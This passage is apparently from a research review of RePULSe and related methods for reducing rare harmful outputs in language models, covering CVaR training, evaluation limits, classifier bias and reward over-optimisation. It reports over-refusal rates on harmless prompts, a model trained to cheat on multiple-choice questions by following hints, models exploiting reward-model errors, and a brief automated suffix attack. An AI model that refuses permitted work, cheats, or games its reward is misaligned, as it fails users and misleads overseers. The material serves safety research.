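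Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting a constant from all rewards below a threshold, which worked about as well. A threshold of −3 reduced outputs scoring below −5 more than a threshold of −5 did (the paper omits the minus signs). They suspect that the model generalises from moderately bad outputs to very bad ones.

The changed reward also shows where RePULSe leads if training includes a KL penalty. The ideal result is the original model tilted by the changed reward:

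p0(y) exp((r(y) − (α/Z) exp(−βr(y))) / τ), rescaled to sum to one

Here Z is the value for the resulting model. With τ = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 1, D has a probability of about 1 in 7 billion, compared with 1 in 12,900 under the ordinary tilt. The probability of C falls from 0.080 to 0.070. The average return is only 0.001 below its maximum of 0.861. Zhao and colleagues point out that some loss is unavoidable, because the ordinary tilt is the only distribution with the highest possible return. The example suggests that the loss can be tiny in principle. But a real model can't adjust each output separately, and they measured a larger trade-off in their experiments.

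### Training on the worst outcomes

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning has long addressed rare, severe failures. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen share of the total probability. In the four-output example, the worst 5% of the original model's outputs consist of D, which has a probability of 1%, and 4 percentage points of C's probability. Without the KL penalty, the CVaR at 5% is (0.01 × −4 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = −0.8.

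Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard way to raise CVaR. The program draws N outputs, keeps the share c with the lowest returns R, and follows

(1 / cN) Σ (R(yᵢ) − η) ∇θ log pθ(yᵢ)

The sum runs over the kept outputs, and η is the highest return among them. No weight is positive, so this method avoids the error that made bad outputs more common in the early version of RePULSe. If the kept outputs have returns of −4, −4, −4, −4 and −3, their weights are −1, −1, −1, −1 and 0.

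The method has two weaknesses. It discards most of the batch, often 95% to 99%, and it can miss good strategies because it trains only on the worst outcomes. Greenberg and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a maze where a short path sometimes leads past a guard who demands a large payment, and a longer path avoids the guard. The worst 5% of attempts are those that meet the guard or never reach the goal, so the method discards any attempt that takes the longer path.

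Training can also stall completely if all the worst outcomes have the same return. Suppose a language model gets a return of 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for a bad one. If 10% of its outputs are bad and the program keeps the worst 5%, every kept output has a return of 0, so η and all the weights are 0.

Greenberg and colleagues begin with the whole batch and gradually reduce the share they keep, so that the program learns from successes first. They also show that sampling directly from the worst share c would reduce the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 1/c, or 100 for the worst 1%. Their sampler does this by choosing difficult training conditions, such as dangerous hours for a self-driving car. A developer can choose difficult prompts in the same way, but no such setting makes a model give a rare bad reply to a particular prompt. RePULSe's learned proposal is meant to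 sample such replies.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied CVaR to language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They sampled outputs from the model itself, trained on the whole batch at first, and then gradually dropped the outputs with the highest returns. The table compares their method with ordinary reward training on GPT-2. Scores are averages for the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher is better.

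| Task | Ordinary reward training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a negative film review positively | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Continue a toxic online comment harmlessly | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Continue a toxic web text harmlessly | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gain on film reviews could be due to chance, since scores varied widely between the three runs. The gains on the other two tasks are clearer. But these scores measure average behaviour on difficult prompts, so they are weak evidence about rare failures. For film reviews, Chaudhary and colleagues also compared only risk levels that kept at least 20% of each batch.

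A newer method makes the share adjustable after training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that receives the desired share as an additional input. They also replace the selection of the worst samples with another formula for CVaR:

CVaR = the maximum over η of [η − (1/c) E[max(η − R, 0)]]

In the four-output example with c = 0.05, η = 0 gives 0 − 20 × 0.04 = −0.8, the same result as before. η = 1 and η = −4 give lower values, −3.8 and −4. A small network learns the best η for each prompt and share, so the program doesn't have to estimate it from a few samples.

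In a test of harmful replies with Pythia-70M, a very small model, the adjustable model scored 8.54 for the worst 20% of outputs. A model trained for that share scored 8.58, and one trained for the worst 90% scored only 5.57. Liu and colleagues also tested models with up to eight billion parameters. The smallest share in their main training runs was 10%, and all samples still came from the model being trained.

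CVaR gives rare failures more weight than average reward does, but only by a fixed factor, which is about 100 for the worst 1% of outputs. The program still has to sample the failures from the model itself.

### Other ways to supply bad samples

RePULSe trains its proposal from the rewards alone. A developer who already knows what the failure looks like may have simpler ways to produce examples of it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) deals with endless repetition, a rare failure in which a model never finishes its reply. Its method produces a repetitive sample by amplifying internal features associated with repetition, then adds that sample to the outputs used in reinforcement learning. On Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and general ability remained competitive on standard tests.

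This supports the central idea of RePULSe on much larger models than Zhao and colleagues used, although repetition is unusually easy to recognise and produce. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) addresses a similar lack of information in reasoning tasks. When all of a model's answers to a problem earn the same reward, there is no difference in reward for reinforcement learning to use. Having the model write a complete unsuccessful answer restored that difference and worked better than two other ways of making negative examples.

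A developer can also train the model to recover after a reply has started badly. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PEARL. The researchers collected bad replies from a model they had deliberately trained to misbehave. PEARL cuts these replies off at random points, has the model continue them, and rewards good continuations. Ordinary reinforcement learning would seldom reach such openings once the model had improved. If one reply in 1,000 starts badly and 90% of those stay bad, reducing the 90% to 9% cuts the number of bad replies tenfold, even if bad openings remain as common.

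In one test, GPT-OSS-20B had learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint to a wrong answer. The hint changed 70.3% of the answers that the model otherwise got right. PEARL reduced this to 2.0%, GRPO without the bad openings to 6.6%, and gradient ascent to 44.7%. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of recorded bad replies, much as RePULSe's second loss does, but unlike RePULSe it used a fixed set of examples and no reward training. The PEARL experiments covered failures that were already known and very common, so they don't show whether PEARL would help against failures that a developer has yet to find.

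## What the RePULSe experiments measured

Zhao and colleagues tested RePULSe on three small language models. In the first test, they calculated the exact probability of a bad output. In the other two, which used chat models, they counted bad outputs in samples. They compared RePULSe with several kinds of reward training. In the main comparisons, every method drew the same number of training samples.

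### An exact test with two-token outputs

The first model, DistilGPT2, completed a single prompt with two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, but the researchers defined bad outputs separately, using the word list mentioned earlier, which has 19 tokens. The probability of a bad output then has two parts:

P(bad) = P(first token is listed) + Σ p(y₁) × P(second token is listed | y₁)

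The sum runs over every first token y₁ that isn't on the list. If the model's first token is a listed one 0.1% of the time, and otherwise its second token is a listed one 0.2% of the time, the total is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.002 ≈ 0.3%. An exact total can distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion, which would take billions of samples if failures were counted instead.

Without a penalty for distance from the original model, all the methods reached a similar average reward, but RePULSe achieved a much lower probability of a bad output. We would expect this if ordinary reward training stops improving once it no longer samples bad outputs.

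Despite the equal rewards, the finished model wrote poor text, typically "member member" or "contributor contributor", because the classifier happened to favour repetition and no penalty preserved fluency. The proposal, the second model that searches for bad outputs, typically wrote "contributor ass". The classifier gave this phrase a low reward, but "ass" isn't among the printed words on the list, so the list measured only part of what RePULSe was meant to suppress.

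The researchers repeated the test with a KL coefficient τ of 10, high enough to keep the model close to the original. The model now wrote varied phrases such as "college professor" and "world leader". Averaged over three runs, RePULSe again reached a lower probability of bad outputs than REINFORCE with a steeper penalty for low rewards, at a similar average return. With τ at 0.1 or 1, the results were essentially the same as without a KL penalty.

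### Two chat models

The other tests used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with 135 million parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with about a billion. The researchers trained both on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some meant to provoke harmful replies. They then sampled replies to other prompts from the same sources, so the measured failure rates apply to this mix of prompts and not to everyday use.

| | SmolLM | Llama |
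|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of a reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL coefficient τ | 0.2 | 2 |
| Reward below which a reply is bad | −5 | −7 |
| Training runs for each choice of settings | 10 | 5 |
| Test prompts | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Replies per test prompt | 5 | 4 |
| Test replies per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |

They compared RePULSe with four baselines:

- proximal policy optimization
- REINFORCE with the ordinary reward
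- REINFORCE with the reward r − α exp(−βr), which penalises low rewards more steeply
- RePULSe without a learned proposal, so that the low-reward samples come from the trained model itself

The last baseline is the most informative about the method because it uses the same second loss as RePULSe and lacks only the search for bad outputs.

A developer can usually get fewer bad outputs by accepting a lower average return, so comparing a single pair of scores isn't enough to tell which method is better. The researchers tried many settings and plotted average return against the share of bad outputs. For each group of methods, they drew a line, called a Pareto frontier, connecting the settings that no other setting in the group beat on both measures.

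RePULSe had the better frontier with both models, but with SmolLM its advantage appeared only among settings with few bad outputs. With Llama, the researchers report an improvement without this restriction.

The experiments also compared the average score of the worst replies, which reflects both how bad the failures are and how many there are. The results were similar, but they came from the same samples and reward models, so they aren't independent confirmation.

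### Equal samples and half the updates

Each RePULSe step draws one set of replies from the proposal and another from the trained model. To compensate, Zhao and colleagues trained the baselines for four passes through the prompts and RePULSe for two. The number of updates follows from the batch sizes, which were 50 prompts for SmolLM and 20 for Llama:

| | SmolLM, REINFORCE | SmolLM, RePULSe | Llama, REINFORCE | Llama, RePULSe |
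|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the prompts | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Replies drawn in training | 400,000 | 400,000 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| Updates of the trained model | 1,600 | 800 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Updates of the proposal | 0 | 800 | 0 | 2,000 |

RePULSe thus had the better frontier even though the model that people would use received half as many updates as the baselines. When the researchers also stopped the baselines after two passes, RePULSe's lead was larger.

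The experiments gave each method the same number of samples, but RePULSe uses more computation per sample. For every two sets of replies, REINFORCE computes two gradients and RePULSe computes three, because both the proposal and the trained model learn from the proposal's replies. RePULSe also keeps a second model in memory. The comparison is still reasonably fair, because writing a reply token by token takes much more computation than running a model once over the finished text.

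Tuning may have given RePULSe a small advantage, because it has all the settings of the steeper-penalty baseline plus a learning rate for the proposal. The more combinations of settings researchers try, the more likely they are to find one that looks good by chance. Averaging each point over five or ten runs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### The cost in average return

With a KL penalty, only the tilt reaches the highest possible return, and it still produces some bad outputs if the original model does. A model that has reached the tilt can therefore become safer only by giving up some return, so Zhao and colleagues look for a better trade-off between return and safety.

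The argument applies only at or near the optimum, because a model that is still far from it can improve on both measures at once. The argument also depends on the penalty. Without the penalty, a model can earn the highest possible reward and never produce a bad output, which is why the first two-token test showed no loss of reward.

We can calculate how large the unavoidable loss is. Suppose bad outputs have a total probability ε under the tilt. The cheapest way to eliminate them is to filter them out and leave the relative odds of all other outputs unchanged. As shown earlier for the filter, the KL divergence between the filtered and unfiltered distributions is −log(1 − ε). The return falls by τ times this amount:

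loss of return = −τ log(1 − ε) ≈ τε

If three in 1,000 of Llama's replies were bad, the loss at its τ of 2 would be about 0.006, while rewards usually run from −10 to 10. If one in 10,000 of SmolLM's replies were bad, the loss at its τ of 0.2 would be 0.00002. Losses this small would be hard to notice in any experiment.

Zhao and colleagues saw larger losses when they gave the second loss term too much weight. These losses must therefore come mostly from changes to acceptable replies, and a more precise way of lowering probabilities could reduce them.

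### How many failures the tests could count

The measure based on the worst replies covered the worst 0.01% of replies for SmolLM and the worst 0.3% for Llama. The researchers chose these shares so that the rewards would be similar to those of replies below the thresholds. Very roughly one in 10,000 SmolLM replies and three in 1,000 Llama replies were therefore bad. This doesn't show that Llama was less safe, because the reward models, thresholds and reply lengths differed.

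At these rates, a run with SmolLM would produce about 5 bad replies among its 50,000 test replies, and ten runs would produce about 50. A run with Llama would produce about 30, and five runs about 150. These counts are enough to detect large differences between methods. If a second method halved SmolLM's failure rate, its ten runs would produce about 25 bad replies instead of 50, a gap that chance rarely produces. If it reduced the rate by a fifth, they would produce about 40, and that difference could easily be chance.

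The tests can't show what happens to failures that occur once in a million replies. A sample of 50,000 replies has only a 5% chance of containing one. If a run produced no bad replies at all, the true rate could be as high as about one in 17,000, at 95% confidence. The two-token test is the only one that could measure much smaller probabilities, but its outputs are far simpler than a chatbot's.

This gap matters because the case for RePULSe is strongest for failures that ordinary training almost never samples. Researchers could narrow it with the methods described earlier for counting rare outputs, or newer ones such as the extrapolation in *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*. They could also use replies from RePULSe's proposal for importance sampling, because the proposal already favours low-reward replies and the program can calculate each reply's probability under both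 models. The resulting estimate would be too low if the proposal missed some kinds of failure.

### Strong penalties and short training

The tests used high KL coefficients, 0.2 and 2. GX-Chen and colleagues described 0.001 as a common setting, although coefficients are hard to compare across reward models with different scales. Zhao and colleagues chose high values because a model that must stay near the original has less to learn, so training could come fairly close to convergence with the computation they had.

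The choice affects what each test measured. Suppose a bad reply scores 10 points below an ordinary one. With Llama's τ of 2, the tilt makes the bad reply only exp(10/2) ≈ 148 times rarer relative to the ordinary one. The target distribution therefore included some of Llama's failures, and REINFORCE with the ordinary reward would have kept them even with perfect training. RePULSe and the steeper penalty both change the target, so they could make these failures rarer.

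With SmolLM's τ of 0.2, a 5-point gap makes the bad reply about 72 billion times rarer. When ordinary replies to the same prompt score that much higher, the target contains almost no bad replies, so the bad replies that remained after training show how far it fell short. The SmolLM test therefore gives better evidence about the problem RePULSe is meant to solve.

The researchers judged the models to be nearly converged because doubling the baselines' training from two passes to four improved their frontiers only modestly. That may be true of the average return, but as explained earlier, a return that has levelled off is little evidence about rare failures.

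RePULSe did less well with lower penalties, where training takes longer to converge. It could still outperform baselines that had the same two passes through the prompts, but baselines with four passes, which drew as many samples as RePULSe, did far better. This is probably the most serious limitation for a developer with a fixed budget. When the model still has much to learn from ordinary reward training, using half the samples to search for failures can hurt results more than it helps.

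Zhao and colleagues reply that they expect RePULSe would eventually win if they could train close to convergence in these settings too, as it came out ahead without any penalty in the two-token test. Their reasoning is plausible, because more ordinary updates become less valuable as training proceeds, while rare failures remain. But two-token completions of a single prompt are weak evidence about how long this would take for a chatbot, or whether the proposal would keep finding failures.

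A developer might save some computation by starting with ordinary reward training and adding the proposal only near the end. In the two-token test with the penalty, the weight of the second loss early in training hardly affected the finished model, which suggests that the proposal may not be needed early on. This would need a separate test, since the proposal would have less time to learn where the failures are.

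### Prompts designed to cause failures

The researchers also tested whether RePULSe made the chat models harder to attack. They chose ten of the test prompts by hand, including requests for insults, false stories and help with crimes, and used an automated attack to add an optimised suffix to each one. They sampled 1,000 replies to each altered prompt and counted the attack as successful if any reply fell below the reward threshold.

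The attacks appeared to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe than against the baselines. With Llama, the improvement came at higher values of α, the weight of the second loss. The researchers cautiously describe this as "some benefit to adversarial robustness", although they write without qualification in the abstract that RePULSe is more robust.

With ten prompts, the success rate in any one run can change only in steps of 10 percentage points. Repeating the training five or ten times shows how much the result varies between runs, but not how it would vary with other prompts, because every run used the same ten. The test also covered only one kind of attack with a fixed amount of effort, so an attacker with more time or another method might have succeeded more often.

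An attack's success rate can fall even if its suffix still increases the model's rate of bad replies by the same factor. If an altered prompt leads to a bad reply once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of at least one bad reply in 1,000 attempts is 63%. If training makes all bad replies ten times rarer, that chance falls to 9.5%. The lower success rate may therefore reflect the general reduction in bad replies more than any particular resistance to altered prompts. The probability of a bad reply per attempt is more relevant to a user or an attacker who gets only a few replies.

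### The reward model as teacher and judge

Both chat tests classified replies as bad using the same reward model that guided training. If a model learned to write harmful replies that the reward model did not score as bad, the test would count this as an improvement. The baselines could benefit in the same way, so the comparison is still fair in that respect. But RePULSe puts much more pressure on low-scoring replies, so it could benefit more from the reward model's scoring mistakes.

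Zhao and colleagues set cautious thresholds, so most of the replies they counted were probably real failures, but the counts exclude any harmful replies that scored above the threshold after training. The two-token test is somewhat reassuring because a fixed word list decided which outputs were bad. A similar check for the chat models would use another classifier or human readers who didn't know which method produced each reply.

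The printed examples suggest that the models learned to refuse harmful requests. The Llama model refused to explain how to steal a friend's car and mentioned the legal consequences, but it still gave ordinary advice about unblocking a drain. Its proposal model gave steps for stealing the car. When asked about the benefits of drinking water, the proposal model drifted into a confused list of metals, so it had found replies that were bad in different ways.

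The SmolLM examples are harder to judge because the replies stop after 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words. SmolLM's answer to the question about the car ends with "I don't have personal experiences or emotions, but", which could have continued into either a refusal or a set of instructions. Llama's limit of 100 tokens is more realistic but still shorter than many chatbot replies.

### Evidence from other researchers

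A limited search in October 2026 found no independent replication, public review or larger test of RePULSe. The paper passed peer review for the conference, but reviewers don't normally repeat the experiments.

Repeating the smaller tests would take little compute, and Zhao and colleagues published their code, data and exact commands. Training SmolLM takes about two hours on one GPU, and training Llama takes a little over four hours on four GPUs. Ten SmolLM runs and five Llama runs with one choice of settings would take about 100 GPU-hours, not counting the search for good settings or the attacks.

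RePULSe outperformed the baselines with both chat models, as the researchers point out, but even the larger model is tiny compared with those behind public chatbots. A test on a much larger model would be more informative. It would have to use longer replies, a lower penalty and a model that already fails rarely, the conditions under which the researchers expect the proposal's search to be hardest. The Qwen-Scope work on endless repetition used larger models, but it didn't test whether a proposal can learn to find failures by itself.

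## Side effects, and errors in the score

All these methods depend on a score from a word list, classifier or reward model, and every score is sometimes wrong. Better sampling can't correct these errors, because they are part of the target's definition and even exact sampling reproduces them. Even with a correct score, lowering the probability of a bad text changes the probabilities of good ones.

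### Harmless text that the classifier rejects

A filter makes a subject rarer if its classifier wrongly rejects texts about that subject more often than other texts, as in the medical-advice example. The same can happen to texts about, or by, a group of people.

Early work on toxic language showed how large such effects can be. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used several methods to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic, then measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. One method that steers the model with a toxicity classifier raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 for tweets in White-Aligned English and 4.3 for tweets containing words for minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original model's perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-Aligned English, and another steering method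 at its strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train the classifiers. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so classifiers learn to associate the names of these groups with toxicity. Crowdworkers rated the detoxified models' continuations consistently lower in quality when the prompt was in African-American English.

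Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed documents with high toxicity scores from its training data and filtered its outputs. The share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 fell from 44% to 1%, according to an automatic classifier. Human readers agreed that toxicity had fallen, but after the strongest interventions they judged most of the texts that still had high toxicity scores to be harmless. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

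False alarms become a larger share of the flagged texts as real failures become rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of all texts are toxic, about 9% of the flagged texts are harmless. If only 0.1% are toxic, about 92% are harmless, and further training against the classifier mostly suppresses harmless text. RePULSe could run into the same problem late in training, when more of the lowest rewards may be mistakes by the reward model.

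Developers can look for this kind of bias by comparing the model's loss, its average negative log-probability per token, on texts about different groups. Filtering the training data raised the loss more for texts about actresses than for texts about actors, and more for African-American English than for White-Aligned English. But the difference in loss can be small even when the bias is large. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it raises the loss on a text of n tokens by at most log(1/ε)/n. For example, a filter that rejected each text about actresses with 99% probability could make such texts almost 100 times rarer, but would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046. Counting the topics in generated texts would show this bias much more clearly.

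### Dialect bias in newer reward models

Dialect bias also affects the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared matching texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. On average, the reward models' agreement with human preferences was 4% lower for African American Language. The models often gave these texts lower rewards, and they favoured replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language.

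*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found a systematic difference between dialects in most of the reward models it tested, but the dialect each model favoured varied by task. A developer therefore can't remove the bias by adding a constant to the reward of every text in one dialect. Deleting a few words from a list wouldn't help either, because tokens found only in the dialect texts scored higher on average than tokens found only in the standard ones.

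For one reward model built on Llama 8B, the average gap was 0.41 in favour of standard English. Under the exponential tilt, a gap of this size multiplies the odds of the standard English text over an otherwise equal one by about 1.5 when τ = 1 and by about 60 when τ = 0.1. Lowering τ to suppress bad outputs therefore also magnifies the bias.

### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot can also become too cautious and refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Researchers measure this over-refusal with collections of harmless prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. A language model labels each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of replies labeled as either kind of refusal.

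*RefusalBench* (2026) tested chatbots on prompts about biological research. In the baseline test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the harmless prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. The published totals imply that both models refused all 120 attempts with the other prompts, so Opus's higher overall refusal rate came entirely from refusing more of the harmless prompts. The test used only 12 harmless prompts, each tried five times, so these rates may not hold for biology questions in general. They also don't show whether the refusals came from the model's training or from a separate safety filter.

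Over-refusal hasn't fallen in every family of models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals when the prompt gave the model a persona from a social group. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than their predecessors, but Gemma2 models refused more than earlier Gemma models. The nine-billion-parameter Gemma2 model refused 13.18% of the prompts in a task about judging offensiveness.

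Even with perfect labels, training can cause over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which proposes a remedy called contrastive refinement, uses a formula for how training on one prompt changes the replies to another. The change depends on how similarly the network processes the two prompts. If it processes "How do I kill a process?" much like "How do I kill a person?", learning to refuse the second can make it refuse the first. Developers can counteract this by rewarding helpful replies to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

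### Over-optimising the reward

The reward model's mistakes also matter more as a program searches harder for high rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, whose experiments also provided the earlier comparison with early stopping. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of annotators to choose the better of two replies in many comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these choices, then optimised language models for the smaller models' scores.

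The large model's score also rose at first, but later fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as this later phase, in which a higher learned reward means a lower true reward.

Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the true reward. If d is the square root of KL(model‖p0), then:

- best-of-N sampling: true reward = d(a − cd)
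- reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − c log d)

The constants a and c depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-N, KL is log N − (N − 1)/N. With a = 1 and c = 0.25, the best-of-N formula gives a maximum true reward of 1 at d = 2, or N ≈ 147. Choosing among more texts than that lowers the true reward, and at about 24 million texts it is back to zero, the same as for a single draw from the original model.

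Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Methods without a reward model can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, using another language model's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

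Random errors alone can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance. True quality then rises by half a point, on average, for each extra point of score, so it doesn't decline as the score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors in their experiments must have been of a different kind.

### Rare texts with enormous mistaken rewards

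*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how a penalty for distance from the original model can fail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument applies to errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t eventually falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. Huge errors are then rare, but much more common than under a bell curve.

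Suppose that for t = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the original model has a probability of 1/t³ of writing a useless text with a mistaken reward of t. Someone changes the model so that it writes one of these texts with probability 10/t and scales down all the other probabilities equally:

| Mistaken reward t | Original probability | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
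| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | about 10 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | about 10 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.000001 | about 10 | 0.00003 |

As the mistaken reward grows, the model can write the text less often and still gain as much reward. The distance from the original model approaches zero, but the average reward stays about 10 points higher and true quality doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can achieve any average reward at an arbitrarily small distance from the original. If true quality has light tails, it can hardly change at such small distances.

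The models in the table earn high returns, but they aren't the best possible under the penalised objective. If t is unlimited, no best model exists, because exp(t/τ) grows faster than t³ and the tilt's normalising constant Z is infinite. Real texts have a limited length, so Z is finite, but a single text can still dominate the target. For example, if the largest mistaken reward is 1,000 and τ = 1, sampling from the target almost always gives the text with that reward, and the penalty is only about 21 points.

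The outcome is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. If true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, lowering τ can raise it without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, and the results mostly suggested light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the best one scored only a few points above an ordinary reply, and the original model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it 1% of the time would have raised the KL by 13.35 and the average reward by less than 0.03.

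That search covered a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out larger errors. Gao and colleagues also saw true quality fall, even though light-tailed, independent errors should not cause this. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality. For example, a reward model might score excellent and terrible replies correctly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. The texts with the highest rewards would then be mediocre replies whose scores were far too high.

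### Targets that limit the damage

A filter that removes only rare failures divides the probability of every accepted text by a number close to 1, so any mistakes it accepts become only slightly more likely.

This protection disappears if the filter accepts only texts with extremely high rewards. In the heavy-tailed example, a threshold of 1,000 could leave only useless texts. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of true quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average quality of the accepted texts returns to the original model's average as the threshold rises.

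Bounding the reward also limits the tilt, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested, but the limit depends on τ. With rewards between −4 and 1, as in the earlier example, τ = 0.1 would let the odds between two texts change by a factor of more than 10²¹, so the bound would offer little protection.

Bounding also discards information that the developer may need. If −5 is the lowest possible reward, training penalizes a mild insult and detailed instructions for violence equally once both reach that limit. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a developer clips the reward of a share-trading program, which then receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

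RePULSe's low-reward target has the opposite weakness, because it gives too much weight to texts with mistakenly low rewards. With a large β, a harmless text that scores slightly below a harmful one can receive nearly all the weight, so RePULSe could use much of its training to suppress the harmless text and do little to suppress the harmful one. A lower limit on the reward would reduce this risk but would also make the worst failures harder to tell apart.

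### How lowering one probability changes the others

Training can damage good outputs even when the score is right. In the four-output example, the softmax function turns four logits into the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Suppose training repeatedly lowers the log-probability of D, the undesirable output. With a step size of 1, each step lowers D's logit by 1 minus D's probability and raises every other logit by that output's own probability. The first step changes the logits of A, B, C and D by +0.50, +0.30, +0.19 and −0.99.

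| Output | Start | After one step | After three steps | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.564 | 0.738 | 0.505 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.277 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.157 | 0.081 | 0.192 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0 |

An output gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average change in score, weighted by the current probabilities. In the first step, that average is 0.37, so A gains probability while B and C, which are both acceptable, lose it. Over three steps, D loses less than 0.01, but A gains about 0.24, almost all of it from B and C. The filter also removes D but hardly changes the probabilities of the other three.

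Researchers call this the squeezing effect because it squeezes probability into the output that was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use it to explain why training too long with DPO on a fixed set of replies can make even the preferred replies less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that DPO, methods for removing knowledge from a model, and reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO all lower some log-probabilities. A log-probability has no lower limit, so this part of the training has no built-in stopping point.

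The effect is largest relative to the benefit when the bad output is already rare. Lowering D's log-probability changes the scores almost as much when D has a probability of 0.0001 as when it has 0.01, but at 0.0001 there is far less probability to remove. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, also attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already distinguishes from good ones. Unlikelihood's much weaker push on rare outputs, mentioned earlier as a drawback, is an advantage here.

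Squeezing might explain some of RePULSe's extra loss of return, although the method's reward training and KL penalty work against squeezing. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how much squeezing remained.

### Preferred answers that become less likely

In a real language model, the scores also depend on one another. The network represents each partial text as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and computes each token's score from that state and a vector for the token. Training that changes the hidden state therefore changes the scores of many tokens at once, which can lower the probability of a preferred answer.

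Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the token vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". We can think of the first number as how negative an answer is and the second as how emphatic. DPO training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction (1, 0) − (2, 1) = (−1, −1). One full step in this direction changes the scores as follows:

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
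|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.85 | 0.533 |
| Never | −3 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.463 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 17 to about 126, so the training objective improves. But "No" becomes less likely, and much of its probability moves to the opposite answer.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They trained three models to prefer one single-token answer over another, using one prompt at a time. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and much of that probability went to versions of "Yes". The effect can be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the notable gains went to other spellings of "yes".

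A larger experiment showed that displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had chat models write two replies to each of many unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train the models to favour refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so training had to favour one refusal over another. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

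To find the pairs that cause the problem, they add up the hidden states of each reply's partial texts. If H⁺ is the sum for the preferred reply and H⁻ the sum for the other one, the similarity score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

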